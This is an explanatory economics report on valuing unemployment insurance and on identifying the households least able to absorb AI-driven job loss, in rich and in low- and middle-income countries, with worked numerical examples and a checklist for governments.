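Suppose Tom in Ohio and Dewi in Jakarta both lose their jobs and cut their spending by 10%. Tom's risk aversion is 2, so the extra value of a dollar when he is out of work is 2 × 0.10 = $0.20, and he would give up $1.20 of his ordinary income to have it then. Dewi's risk aversion is 5, so the extra value is 5 × 0.10 = $0.50, and she would give up $1.50.

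They could arrive at the same 10% for quite different reasons, as Chetty and Looney (2006), in *Consumption smoothing and the welfare consequences of social insurance in developing economies*, explain. In their model, θ measures how much harder it is to raise a dollar in bad times than in good ones. A household keeps raising money until the next dollar is no longer worth the trouble, which leads to

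proportional fall in spending = 1 − (1/θ)^(1/γ).

A 10% fall in spending implies a θ of about 1.23 for Tom and 1.69 for Dewi. Perhaps Tom borrowed from a brother, while Dewi spent the money for her son's school fees. She dreads cutting food so much that she resorted to much more painful ways of raising money before she let her spending fall.

| | Tom | Dewi |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in spending | 10% | 10% |
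| Risk aversion (γ) | 2 | 5 |
| Extra difficulty of raising a dollar while out of work | 23% | 69% |
| Value of one more dollar of insurance, simple formula | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| The same, with Chetty's correction | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The correction in the last row is needed because the value of an extra dollar rises faster and faster as spending falls, while the simple formula assumes it rises at a constant rate. Chetty multiplies the gain by 1 + ½ρ × the fall in spending, where ρ, the coefficient of relative prudence, measures this acceleration. With the most common mathematical form for v′, ρ is γ + 1. In his calculations, the simple formula sometimes put the best benefit more than 30% too low, while the corrected formula was never off by more than 4%.

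If ε is 0.5, which Chetty and Finkelstein give as the consensus estimate, and people are in work 95% of the time, the cost of moral hazard is 0.53. Dewi's gain is just below that under the simple formula and above it under the corrected one, so the correction makes a higher benefit worth its cost for her. It would not be worth its cost for Tom, even if ε were 0.3, one of the lower estimates, which would reduce the cost of moral hazard to 0.32.

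### Where the formula fails

The result depends heavily on γ, and economists disagree about its size. Chetty and Finkelstein report estimates from 1 to well above 10, based on insurance purchases, share prices and game shows. If spending falls 10%, the value of another dollar could therefore be anywhere from 0.1 to more than 1.

Landais and Spinnewijn (2020), in *The Value of Unemployment Insurance*, used Swedes' spending of extra local welfare payments to estimate how much harder it is to raise money while unemployed. Someone who can easily borrow or save has little reason to spend a windfall at once, so a person who spends most of it probably finds money hard to raise. Unemployed Swedes spent about 55 of every extra 100 kronor, leaving 45 for other uses such as saving. When employed, they spent about 44 and kept 56. The ratio of spending to the remainder was 1.2 when they were unemployed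 and 0.8 when they were employed, which makes money about 60% harder to raise while unemployed. By their reasoning, a krona is therefore worth at least 60% more to someone out of work.

Yet the same workers' spending had fallen by only about 13%. With the values of γ that economists usually assume, that fall would make the extra krona worth only 10% to 50% more. To reconcile the two results, γ would have to be about 4 to 8. If Swedes are that averse to a loss, a value of 5 does not seem extreme for a family near hunger.

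Near subsistence the formula can fail completely. Suppose a family needs $100 a month for food and spends exactly that. When the father loses his job, the family sells his tools and keeps spending $100, so the formula puts the value of insurance at zero. With a benefit, the family would have kept the tools and eaten the same, so a spending survey would miss the whole gain. Chetty notes that a strict minimum breaks one of his assumptions, but he considers it a pathological case, since most people do cut back when their benefits are lower. The Indonesian figures partly support him, because families there ate less rice. But surveys can also miss the value of insurance to a household that is only close to the minimum. If its γ were 20, a 2.5% fall in spending would put the value of insurance at 0.50, the same as Dewi's, and few surveys could detect so small a fall.

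Chetty also assumes that people plan sensibly. Gerard and Naritomi, in *Job Displacement Insurance and (the Lack of) Consumption-Smoothing*, used shop receipts to track the spending of workers in the Brazilian state of São Paulo, where dismissed employees receive lump sums averaging 4.7 months' pay on top of monthly benefits. Their spending rose by about 35% when they lost their jobs, then fell to 14% below its old level once the money ran out. Measuring spending only in the first month would therefore have hidden the loss. Workers dismissed for misconduct received nothing, and their spending dropped at once and stayed down. Gerard and Naritomi think the best explanation is present bias, a tendency to give too much weight to the present. If so, part of the later fall results from earlier overspending, and the same benefit would protect people better if it were paid in instalments.

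The formula also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to an unemployed person as to a worker who spends the same amount. But an unemployed person no longer pays to commute and has more time to cook, so part of a 10% fall in spending may cause no hardship. In that respect, the formula overstates the value of insurance.

Chetty's assumption that benefits leave wages and the number of jobs unchanged matters most when many workers lose their jobs at once. In a town with far more displaced workers than openings, someone who searched less would leave an opening for someone else. Longer benefits might then add little to total unemployment, and the cost of moral hazard would be lower than studies of ordinary times suggest. Chetty and Finkelstein also warn that the method can judge only small changes to an existing benefit, so it cannot show what a country without unemployment insurance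 would gain from introducing it.

### Income given up in advance

A family may also look safe because it avoided profitable risks long before any loss, as Dercon's Tanzanian farmers did by planting sweet potatoes. In *Wealth, Weather Risk and the Composition and Profitability of Agricultural Investments*, Rosenzweig and Binswanger (1989) measured the cost of this caution using the Indian village surveys that Townsend also used. The surveys recorded each family's land, animals and equipment every year, along with daily rainfall. Farm profits in the villages had a coefficient of variation, which compares typical swings with the average, of 127, against 39 for the earnings of young white men in the United States.

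The investments that earned most on average also suffered most from bad weather. Where the weather was riskier, farmers chose safer investments and made less profit, and the loss was considerably larger for poorer farmers. The richest fifth did not change their investments. This made incomes more unequal than differences in wealth alone would have.

Not everyone accepted that risk matters this much. *Risk Production and Saving* (Morduch 1999) reports that farmers in central India disliked risk at least moderately in experiments, yet statistical studies of the same farmers found that risk hardly affected what they planted. Some economists concluded that farmers cared more about expected profit and faced other, more important limits. One such limit could be a lack of cash. Stefan Dercon and Luc Christiaensen (2011) tried to separate the effects of risk and lack of cash on fertiliser use in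 Ethiopia, where farmers must buy fertiliser before knowing whether it will rain. They used past rainfall to estimate how little each household could expect to consume after a failed harvest. Households that could expect to consume less used less fertiliser, even after accounting for limited access to credit.

The strongest evidence comes from an experiment in *Agricultural Decisions after Relaxing Credit and Risk Constraints*, in which Karlan, Osei and colleagues randomly divided 502 maize-farming households in northern Ghana into four groups. One group received cash, averaging $420 per farmer, another received free insurance that paid out according to rainfall, worth $47 an acre, a third received both, and the fourth received neither. If farmers were short of money, cash should raise their investment, and free insurance should slightly reduce it, because an insured farmer has less need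 to provide for next year. If they were held back by fear of drought, insurance should raise investment and cash should do little.

Insurance raised investment strongly, and cash had a relatively small effect. The insured farmers had received no money, so they must have funded the extra investment themselves, which suggests that many could have invested more all along. Karlan and colleagues caution that the two grants are not directly comparable in size. Still, a survey of the uninsured farmers' spending in a good year would have shown no problem, although they were earning less than they could have.

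### Harm that outlasts the job loss

Harm to a household may also persist after its spending recovers. Britto, Melo and Sampaio (2022), in *The Kids Aren't Alright*, linked Brazilian employment records to the school records of 37 million children, and compared children whose parents lost jobs in mass layoffs with similar children whose parents did not. A parent's job loss reduced school enrolment by 0.4 percentage points over two years, compared with an ordinary dropout rate of about 6%. Among poorer families, whom they could follow for six years, the effect on dropping out grew to as much as 1.5 points. The effect was greatest in the poorest quarter of families and absent in the richest, although some better-off parents moved their children from private to weaker public schools.

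Money clearly matters here, though stress at home could explain some of the effect. Britto and colleagues compared parents who just qualified for unemployment benefits with parents who just missed out because of the date of their dismissal. For teenagers in poorer families, an average of 2.7 months of benefits raised enrolment by 1.4 percentage points over the next three years.

Hunger can do permanent damage even sooner. John Hoddinott and Bill Kinsey found in 2001 that Zimbabwean children aged one to two lost 1.5 to 2 centimetres of growth after a drought and mostly failed to catch up, while older children's growth did not slow. The same cut in food may therefore harm two households very differently, depending on the age of the youngest child.

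Selling assets could leave a family poor for good, though economists disagree about how often this happens. Suppose a herder needs ten cows to feed a family from milk and calves. If a herd of 15 loses four, the family can live on the remaining 11 while calves rebuild the herd. If a herd of 12 loses four, the remaining eight are too few, and the family has to keep selling animals to eat until none are left. Michael Carter and Christopher Barrett described such thresholds in 2006. A household below the threshold is in a poverty trap, meaning that its own poverty keeps it poor, so a temporary shock causes a lasting loss.

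In *Why Do People Stay Poor?* (2022), Clare Balboni and colleagues tested the idea by following 6,000 households that began in extreme poverty in rural Bangladesh, where a programme gave cows to the poorest households in randomly chosen villages. Over 11 years, households that the gift lifted above a certain level of assets kept accumulating more and moved from casual labour into keeping livestock, while those still below that level slid back. However, a 2014 review of the wider evidence by Aart Kraay and David McKenzie had found that incomes as stagnant as the theory predicts were rare. Both findings could be right, since the Bangladeshi households were among the poorest anywhere and had few other ways to earn a living.

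The amount of help displaced workers need depends on whether they can fall into such a trap. If Joe is trapped without his car, $5,000 at the right moment could save him from a lifetime of lower pay, while $2,000 might do no lasting good. If he would recover slowly anyway, each dollar speeds his recovery a little, and there is no threshold to reach. Studies of cows can't show which is true for workers who lose their cars.

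### What to record, before and after a job loss

In the second month after they were dismissed, Ana and Joe might both have spent $3,000. An analyst who recorded only income and spending would see that Joe had less income, but would have to ask a few more questions to learn that he had sold his transport to work.

| What to record | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Where the money for each month's spending came from, with interest rates and sale prices | How much the household paid to keep its spending steady |
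| Whether it sold anything that someone used to earn a living | The risk of lower earnings later |
| Whether children are still enrolled, and in what kind of school | Harm that may not affect income for years |
| Hours worked by everyone else, including children | Effort that replaced the lost wage |
| Staple foods eaten and meals skipped, with the age of the youngest child | Whether cuts have reached essentials at a dangerous age |
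| What the household did with a small, unexpected payment | How hard it finds it to raise money |

The timing of a household survey matters as much as its questions. The Brazilian receipts suggest surveying households before the job loss, soon after it and again when benefits end, and the school records suggest surveying them again several years later.

The Ghanaian results are a reason to interview people who still have jobs. Fear of AI may already be hurting them, though this is an inference from farming. Suppose a call-centre worker could take a $6,000 course that would raise her pay by $2,400 a year. If there is a 10% chance each year that AI takes over the new trade too, she can expect about $23,000 in extra pay over a thirty-year career. If the chance is 50%, she can expect only $4,800, which is less than the price of the course. Since nobody can tell her which figure is closer, she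 may sensibly keep the money in the bank.

She may have no real choice. Chetty and Finkelstein report that the median American who loses a job has less than $200 in liquid savings. A worker with little in the bank who pays for a course and is dismissed before finishing it could end up like Joe. People with the least savings would then train least, much as the poorest Indian farmers took the fewest risks.

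Fear could also push people toward training, since a threatened job makes a new skill more valuable. Chetty and Looney mention anecdotal evidence that applications to American graduate schools rise in recessions. A trial like the one in Ghana could show which effect is stronger. Researchers would promise a randomly chosen group of exposed workers a payment if they were displaced, then compare their enrollment in training with that of a group promised nothing.

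## Finding the workers least able to absorb job loss in rich countries

A government that wants to help workers before AI takes their jobs cannot follow all of them closely, so it must choose whom to look at first. Analysts often start by ranking occupations by AI exposure. Many use scores developed in 2023 by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, a team led by OpenAI researchers. For each task that the US Department of Labor lists for an occupation, people and an AI model judged whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, would at least halve the time the task takes without lowering the quality of the work.

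Such a ranking shows where work may change, but it is a poor guide to who would suffer, because many of the most exposed jobs pay well and the people in them tend to have savings and other options. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, therefore compare exposure with adaptive capacity, which they score for 356 American occupations covering 95.9% of the workforce.

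| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity (0 to 100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web and digital interface designers | 68% | 100 | 111,000 |
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| Court, municipal and license clerks | 58% | 11 | 170,000 |
| Computer and information systems managers | 56% | 99 | 646,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |

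A government that worked down the exposure column would reach the web designers and marketing managers before the secretaries, and the office clerks last.

Exposure is also a weak predictor of which jobs will disappear. *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"* (Papanikolaou, 2025), a comment on an earlier draft of the study, contrasts two kinds of automation. Automatic switching could do nearly everything a telephone operator did, and demand for operators collapsed. A program that files expense reports takes over a small part of an economist's job and leaves more time for the rest, so employers may want more economists. But the economists already in the job may not benefit. Papanikolaou cites his research with Leonid Kogan and others on American earnings from 1980 to 2010, which found that technologies that raised demand for an occupation modestly reduced the earnings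 of people already in it, while newcomers earned more.

The scores are unstable. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe an attempt to repeat the 2023 exercise with three newer AI models as judges. Average exposure varied 3.6-fold, and the models' ratings differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix physical and mental work. Lund and colleagues also report that no single score predicted unemployment risk well in a comparison of ten years of exposure measures. Manning and Aguirre use the 2023 scores, so their results share this weakness.

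### How the adaptive capacity index works

Manning and Aguirre build their index from four measurements of each occupation. One is its workers' median net liquid wealth, meaning everything a worker owns apart from a home, a business and vehicles, minus debts such as credit card balances. They take the logarithm of this median, so a rise from $1,000 to $2,000 counts as much as one from $50,000 to $100,000.

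Another is how well the occupation's skills would transfer to other jobs. For each pair of occupations, i and j, they calculate how similar the required skills and activities are, s, with 1 for a perfect match. They then average the similarities, giving more weight to occupations that employ many people, E, or that the government expects to grow, at rate g, over ten years:

transferability of occupation i = sum over j of [E × s × (1 + g)] / sum over j of [E × (1 + g)].

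Suppose there are only two other jobs. The first employs 3 million people, and a clerk's skills match it at 0.9. The second employs 1 million, and the match is 0.6. If neither job is expected to grow or shrink, the clerk's transferability is the average match weighted by employment, (2.7 + 0.6)/4, or about 0.83. If the government expects the first job to shrink by half, transferability falls to (1.35 + 0.6)/2.5, or 0.78.

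The other two measures are the density of the local job market, based on workers per square mile where the occupation's members work, and the share of its members aged 55 or over. The density measure includes jobs of every kind, so an occupation whose members mostly work in big cities scores well on this measure even if firms there have stopped hiring for it.

Manning and Aguirre first pull extreme values in to the 1st and 99th percentiles, so that a few unusual occupations cannot distort the scale. Because these quantities come in different units, they then convert each one into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average. They reverse the sign for age because older workers usually find it harder to recover from job loss. Here is the calculation for a call-centre occupation, with invented figures.

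| Measurement | Call-centre staff | Average | Standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of median net liquid wealth ($1,100) | 7.0 | 8.5 | 2.0 | −0.75 |
| Skill transferability | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Logarithm of local job density | 5.9 | 5.8 | 0.5 | +0.20 |
| Share aged 55 or over | 27% | 23% | 8% | −0.50 after reversal |

The four z-scores average −0.39. The last step ranks all the occupations by this average. If the occupations below call-centre staff employ 22% of workers, call-centre staff have an adaptive capacity of 0.22, or 22 on the scale of 0 to 100.

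Manning and Aguirre then consider this score alongside exposure. They count an occupation as highly exposed if its exposure is in the top quarter, at least 46%, and as having low adaptive capacity if its score is in the bottom quarter. With an exposure of 50%, the invented occupation would fall into both groups.

### Six million exposed workers with little to fall back on

Workers who are more exposed to AI also tend to have more capacity to adapt to job loss, with a correlation of about 0.50. Of the 37.1 million workers in the top quarter for exposure, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity. Savings account for much of this pattern, since liquid wealth has a correlation of 0.59 with exposure, compared with 0.23 for transferable skills.

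About 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the workforce studied, are in occupations with high exposure and low adaptive capacity. Most do clerical or administrative work. In *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that about 86% of the 6.1 million are women. Office clerks, secretaries and medical secretaries make up 5 million of the total.

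A government could not easily find these workers by targeting particular places. They hold between 2.4% and 6.9% of local jobs, with the highest shares in college towns and state capitals, where universities and public offices employ many clerks. Even in the town with the highest share, a programme for all workers would spend about 93% of its money on people outside the group.

Another version of the study's abstract gives smaller numbers: 34.7 million highly exposed workers, of whom 23.9 million have above-median adaptive capacity and 3.3 million have low capacity. It covers 300 occupations and 91.9% of the workforce. This version is probably older, although it appears on the page for Manning and Aguirre's chapter in a 2026 book, *The Economics of Transformative AI*. The 356-occupation paper is dated 9 January 2026, and one copy of the smaller figures is at a web address that resembles the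 title of the draft Papanikolaou discussed in September 2025.

Wider coverage explains part of the difference, but probably not all. Between the versions, the highly exposed group grew by 2.4 million and its badly placed subgroup by 2.8 million, which suggests that some occupations included in both versions moved into the bottom quarter. General office clerks alone could account for nearly all of the change, since there are 2.5 million of them and their score of 22 is just below the cut-off of 25.

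The same arithmetic makes 6.1 million a rough figure. Medical secretaries score 23 and insurance sales agents 24. If those two occupations and the office clerks had each scored a few points higher, the total would be 2.3 million. Interpreters and translators are not on the list because they score 29, although their exposure of 82% is among the highest.

### Where the index can mislead

The index gives its four parts equal weight, so a strength in one can cancel a weakness in another. An occupation whose members have almost no savings but live in big cities can score as average, although living near many employers does not give them money for rent while they look for work. Papanikolaou would prefer weights based on evidence about how much each characteristic protects people who lose jobs. He also suggests a version that includes housing wealth, the main form of saving for many households.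 Manning and Aguirre leave it out because a family cannot quickly turn its house into cash. They tried other ways of building the index, and exposed clerical workers still scored poorly. But Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the scores of individual occupations are more sensitive to such choices.

The index also gives everyone in an occupation the same score. Ana and Joe answered calls for the same company, so they would get the same adaptive capacity score, even though Ana had $18,000 in the bank and Joe had nothing. A programme that chose occupations by their scores would pay Ana if call-centre staff qualified, but would miss a web designer with no money.

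The research behind the four parts is mostly about people who lost jobs while similar jobs nearby survived. Manning and colleagues warn that if AI affects a cluster of related occupations at once, the number of openings may matter more than the worker's own characteristics. This problem affects the transferability measure most. A secretary's skills best match those of receptionists and office clerks, whose tasks AI could also do, so some of the measured adaptability may only be the ability to move between shrinking jobs. An analyst could recalculate the measure without highly exposed destinations and see which occupations score lower.

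The index leaves out dependants, health insurance and access to benefits. Suppose Rosa and Paul are both office clerks with $4,000 in savings, each would get $1,400 a month in unemployment benefit, and each household needs $3,200 a month. Rosa is raising two children alone. After the benefit she is short by $1,800 a month, so her savings last a little over two months. Paul's wife takes home $2,000 a month, so the couple can pay their bills for as long as his benefit lasts. If Rosa's health insurance came with her job and a replacement costs $600 a month, her savings last less than two months. Many workers don't qualify for any unemployment benefit.

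### What happened to people who lost their jobs

People who lose their jobs often have large and lasting losses in earnings, which depend on when they lose the job as well as on who they are. In a 2011 study, Steven Davis and Till von Wachter followed American men who had been with their employers for at least three years and lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Over the following 20 years, these men lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their old earnings if national unemployment was below 6% when they were laid off, and 2.8 years if it was above 8%. For a man who earned $50,000 a year, that is $70,000 or $140,000. If AI displaced many people at once, each of them could therefore lose about twice as much as someone laid off when unemployment is low.

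Recent figures are less dramatic, but pay recovery has worsened. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2025, 3.3 million Americans lost jobs they had held for at least three years, and 66.1% of them had work again by January 2026. Among those who went from one full-time job to another, only about 49% earned as much as before, down from about 62% in the previous survey, according to Distribution Strategy Group's *Manufacturing Worker Displacement Jumps, Raising Demand Questions for Distributors*. Probably no more than about a third of all the displaced workers had both found work and recovered their old pay.

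Older workers do worse on most measures. Manning and Aguirre cite Henry Farber's finding that displaced Americans aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be back in work than those aged 35 to 44. The evidence on education is mixed. In one American study they cite, displaced workers with bachelor's degrees took wage cuts of 20%, compared with 3% for those who had not finished high school. A Swedish study found smaller losses among better-educated workers. If the American pattern holds for AI, many of the 26.5 million well-placed workers could lose more income than the clerks, though they would have more savings to help them adjust.

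Andersen and colleagues found in 2023 that when someone in a Danish household lost a job, the household cut its spending by 30% of the lost income. Money in the bank was the main reason households did not cut more.

A 2020 study by Peter Ganong and colleagues, which linked American bank accounts to race, found that after a similar fall in income, Black households cut their spending about 50% more than white households, and Hispanic households about 20% more. Differences in liquid wealth, such as savings, accounted for nearly all of the gap. The study looked at ordinary changes in monthly pay, which were small and temporary, so it is only indirect evidence about losing a job. Black workers are also more likely to be unemployed. In August 2026, the unemployment rate was 6.0% among Black Americans, 4.8% among Hispanic Americans and 3.7% among white Americans, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics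 figures reported by Hunt Scanlon (2026).

Low adaptive capacity need not be permanent. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* studies mostly low-income displaced workers and estimates that training raised earnings by about $1,470 a quarter for those from AI-exposed jobs. People who trained for AI-intensive work gained 29% less than similarly exposed people who chose more general courses. The gains came mostly from years when employers were short of staff, so the same courses might help a clerk much less if she loses her job in a slump.

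### Starting from the household

Analysts can avoid relying on occupation averages by starting with household income. In *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers*, a brief for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Kneebone and Holmes (2025) used 2023 census data to identify households with incomes below 80% of their area's median, then looked at the jobs their members held. This method leaves out a low-paid worker with a high-earning spouse, and may include a fairly well-paid worker who supports a large family on one wage.

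By their measure, 30.6 million American workers were highly exposed to AI, and more than 6 million of these, or 20%, lived in lower-income households. Half of this lower-income group worked in office and administrative jobs, compared with a third of all highly exposed workers, and 62% were women. The group's median earnings were $28,000 a year, compared with $23,000 for all workers in lower-income households. For many poorer families, an exposed office job is one of the better jobs available, and losing it could mean taking lower-paid shop or kitchen work.

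Both studies count about 6 million workers, but largely different people. Around 3 million of the workers in Kneebone and Holmes's count have non-clerical jobs, such as accountant, software developer or cashier. Manning and Aguirre's badly placed group includes only about 600,000 non-clerical workers, so it must miss most of those 3 million. It also includes about 5.5 million clerical workers, of whom perhaps 3 million at most live in lower-income households. This comparison is rough because the studies measure exposure differently and use different surveys, but it suggests that a government using only one method would overlook millions of people whom the other would find.

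Household income can also miss workers who could not absorb a job loss. A couple who each earn $35,000 may be above the limit until one is dismissed, and may have no savings. Kneebone and Holmes measure income, so they cannot distinguish this couple from one with a year's pay in the bank.

### Young people without an occupation

Both methods miss Lena, the graduate who applied to the call centre and heard nothing. She has no occupation to score, and Kneebone and Holmes count only people who earned something in the past year. If she lives with well-off parents, a list of poor households wouldn't include her either.

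The index may make occupations that employ many young people look safe, because a low share of workers over 55 raises the score. Manning and Aguirre tried versions that also count workers under 25, but their main version leaves them out. They cite a study in which young American men who lost their jobs earned 18.3% less at first and still 9.1% less after five years. Papanikolaou points out that future earnings make up most of a young person's wealth, so a small but lasting pay cut can cost a 25-year-old more than a 60-year-old.

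The closest evidence on people who never got the job comes from graduates who entered the labour market in recessions. Philip Oreopoulos and colleagues found in 2012 that Canadian graduates who started in a typical recession earned about 9% less at first, and that the gap halved within five years and closed within ten. If Lena had expected $45,000 a year, a gap like that would cost her about $20,000 in all. But entry-level office jobs might not return the way jobs do after a recession. Some employers told Kneebone and Holmes that they had put off filling planned roles to see whether their existing staff could manage with AI.

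### A checklist for finding households at risk

Governments in rich countries already hold much of the data they need to find these workers, but usually in separate offices. A task force set up by SCSP, an American think tank on technology and national security, concluded in its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026) that the United States does not yet have the data to track AI's effects in real time at the necessary scale. The steps below rely mostly on older administrative records, which are good enough for a first list of vulnerable workers.

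1. Link tax, payroll and benefit records by household, so that partners' earnings and dependent children are visible. Where the law forbids linking, a census survey can at least show how many such households there are and where they live.
2. Estimate savings from the interest and dividends on tax returns. At 4% interest, Ana's $18,000 would earn $720 a year, while Joe would report nothing. Some people keep money in accounts that pay no interest, so a household should be able to correct the estimate.
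3. Check from contribution records whether each worker would qualify for unemployment benefit and for how long, and whether the family's health cover depends on the job.
4. Work out how long the household could manage: liquid savings ÷ (essential monthly spending − benefits − other income). Rosa's answer is about two months. This puts savings, dependants and benefits into one unit, so nobody has to choose weights for them.
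5. Compare that figure with how long a search would probably take, given the worker's age, years with the same employer and local vacancies. Leave out vacancies in occupations that AI also threatens.
6. Use exposure last, to decide which households to contact first, and use several scores because they disagree. A household that could manage for only two months belongs on the list even if its jobs look safe.
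7. Match school and university leavers to payroll records, and flag those with no earnings after a year who are not studying. Lena would appear here.
8. Run the same steps on records from five years ago and see whether the people they flag who then lost jobs really did fall into debt, leave work or move to lower pay. If they did no worse than the others, change the method before spending money on it.

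## Finding the households most at risk in low- and middle-income countries

Generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code, threatens a smaller share of jobs in poor countries than in rich ones. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) puts about 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, against 14.2% in high-income countries. AI could make another 16.2% of jobs in the poorer group more productive, close to the 18.7% that the World Bank (2026) gave for rich countries when it released the report. Poorer countries have 3.6 jobs that AI could make more productive for each one it could replace, compared with 1.3 in rich countries.

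These figures count jobs, but the harm also depends on what a family has left after losing a job, so the figures alone don't show that rich countries have more to worry about.

### How the 4.5% is built

The percentages draw on *Disruption without Dividend?*, a World Bank background paper by Paweł Gmyrek, Mariana Viollaz and Hernan Winkler. They use an index from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work, that divides 436 occupations into 3,123 tasks and scores each task for how far generative AI could do it. If nearly all of an occupation's tasks score high, as in data entry, its jobs count as at risk of automation. If the scores are mixed, AI is more likely to help the people who do the work. The researchers then count how many people hold each kind of job in 137 countries.

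These percentages depend on the chosen cut-off, which treats about a quarter of occupations as exposed. A cut-off at the median occupation would give much higher ones. The scores also measure what AI could do, whether or not anybody uses it, so a clerk with a paper ledger gets the same score as a clerk with a laptop. Yet in April 2025, nearly 25% of internet users in high-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 0.7% in low-income countries.

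Current exposure estimates are also based on today's tasks. About 21% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries are now exposed to AI, including jobs at risk and jobs that could gain. The World Bank projects that this share will reach 25% by 2035 if AI spreads slowly to new occupations, and more than half if AI becomes able to do manual work in factories and on farms.

One of the World Bank's other figures is not reliable enough for planning. The Bank estimates that workers and firms with high exposure to AI and little capacity to use it well make up about 10% of employment in these countries, or 43 million workers. That would mean only 430 million workers in total, yet on the same page the Bank counts 1.6 billion workers there without any social protection.

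### What workers have to fall back on

The ILO's *World Social Protection Report 2024–26* found that 16.7% of unemployed people worldwide received an unemployment benefit. It also estimated how many people had at least one benefit, such as a child grant or a pension, in 2023. The spending figures below come from the World Bank.

| Countries, by income per person | People with at least one benefit | Spending on social protection, share of GDP |
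|---|---|---|
| Low-income | 9.7% | 1.6% |
| Lower-middle-income | 32.4% | 3.7% |
| Upper-middle-income | 71.2% | 6.4% |
| High-income | 85.9% | – |

Low-income countries can add little to the 16.7%, since fewer than one in ten of their people receive anything. The World Bank is slightly less bleak, saying that three in four people in low-income countries get no benefit if they lose their job. The definitions probably differ, because the World Bank's coverage statistics for social insurance include people who live with someone who receives a payment. Another 400 million workers in low- and middle-income countries would get too little to cushion the loss of a job.

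The workers most exposed to AI often have the most social protection to lose. Most jobs that generative AI could automate are office jobs, and many of those are formal, meaning that employers register them with the authorities. Worldwide, 70% of formal workers contribute to some social protection scheme, compared with 37% of informal workers. In most low- and middle-income countries this protection is tied to the job, so a clerk who loses her job also loses her health cover and pension contributions.

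### How a smaller risk can do more harm

Suppose Grace earns $400 a month answering calls for an American retailer from an office in Nairobi. When a chatbot replaces her, she gets no benefit and has no income for two months. She then sells second-hand clothes from a stall for $200 a month, and after 18 months of this she finds another office job at her old pay. She has lost $800 while out of work and $3,600 while running the stall, a total of $4,400, or eleven months' pay. Ana lost similar work in a rich country. Her benefit replaced half her wages for six months, so her uninsured loss was three months' pay.

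Suppose that, among 1,000 workers in each kind of country, every at-risk job disappears and everyone who loses one fares like Ana or Grace.

| | High-income country | Low- or middle-income country |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost per 1,000 workers | 142 | 45 |
| Uninsured loss for each, in months' pay | 3 | 11 |
| Total loss, in months' pay | 426 | 495 |

The poorer country loses less than a third as many jobs as the richer one but has the larger total loss in months' pay. Since 14.2 is about 3.2 times 4.5, this happens whenever each job loss there costs more than about 3.2 times as many months' pay. Ana lost more dollars than Grace ($9,000 against $4,400), but months' pay is a better guide to what a family can bear. Months' pay still understates the harm to Grace, because each further cut in spending hurts more than the last. With a risk aversion of 2, living on half the usual spending for a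 month does twice as much harm as it would if every dollar cut hurt only as much as the first.

The result assumes that firms in both countries automate the same share of the jobs at risk. If firms in the poorer country automated only half as many, the total would fall to about 250 and the rich country would be worse off. So far the evidence favours this slower automation in poorer countries. The World Bank cites a study of online job advertisements in 84 economies, which found that demand for easily replaced work fell strongly in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release, while the fall elsewhere was too small to distinguish from zero. But online advertisements cover poor countries badly. And slow adoption in Kenya would not protect Grace, because the retailer that decides whether to use a chatbot is American.

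### Call centres and back offices

Evidence from South Asia suggests that foreign customers make a difference to how AI affects hiring. The World Bank compared job advertisements from about 196,000 firms before and after ChatGPT's release. Firms with high exposure to AI cut their postings by 1.6% relative to firms with low exposure, and the effect was larger among firms with foreign owners or customers than among purely local ones. Monthly listings fell by about 20% for the most exposed white-collar jobs, which AI can readily do alone.

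Call centres are the clearest case of jobs at risk from AI adoption abroad. Outsourced office work, from customer calls to data processing, has helped India and the Philippines create jobs and grow. The World Bank warns that companies in rich countries may need fewer overseas workers as AI does more of this work. Few of the firms it surveyed in India, Kenya and five other countries expected to cut staff because of their own AI adoption. But a question about a firm's own plans would miss the jobs a call centre could lose when a client abroad adopts AI.

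Studies disagree about how AI affects outsourcing. The World Bank cites one that found AI increased outsourcing by making workers abroad more productive, another that found no measurable effect, and a third that found losses on online platforms.

That uncertainty is a reason for officials in India or the Philippines to act now, while the employers still exist and pay contributions for their staff. An agency can reach a call-centre worker much more easily through her employer than it can a year after she has left.

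Governments also employ many exposed clerks. In many emerging and developing economies, the public sector provides 15% to 30% of formal jobs, and much of the work is data entry, record keeping and drafting. A tax office that automates data entry can retrain its clerks to audit returns. If it doesn't, they will be in the same position as workers whose call centre has closed.

### Online freelancers in Kenya

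Freelancers who find work through websites such as Upwork do similar tasks without an employer. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, modelled four kinds of online work and then surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi and interviewed 20 of them. The model scores each task on how far AI could automate it, substitute for the worker or enhance what the worker does. It combines the three into a measure of disruption:

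disruption = 1 − (1 − substitution) × (1 − automation) × (1 − enhancement).

For drafting an article, the scores are 0.45, 0.29 and 0.71, so disruption is 1 − 0.55 × 0.71 × 0.29, or about 0.89. Most of that comes from enhancement, which may be good for the writer. The average across all four occupations is 0.913, which means the work will change a great deal, not that 91% of it will vanish.

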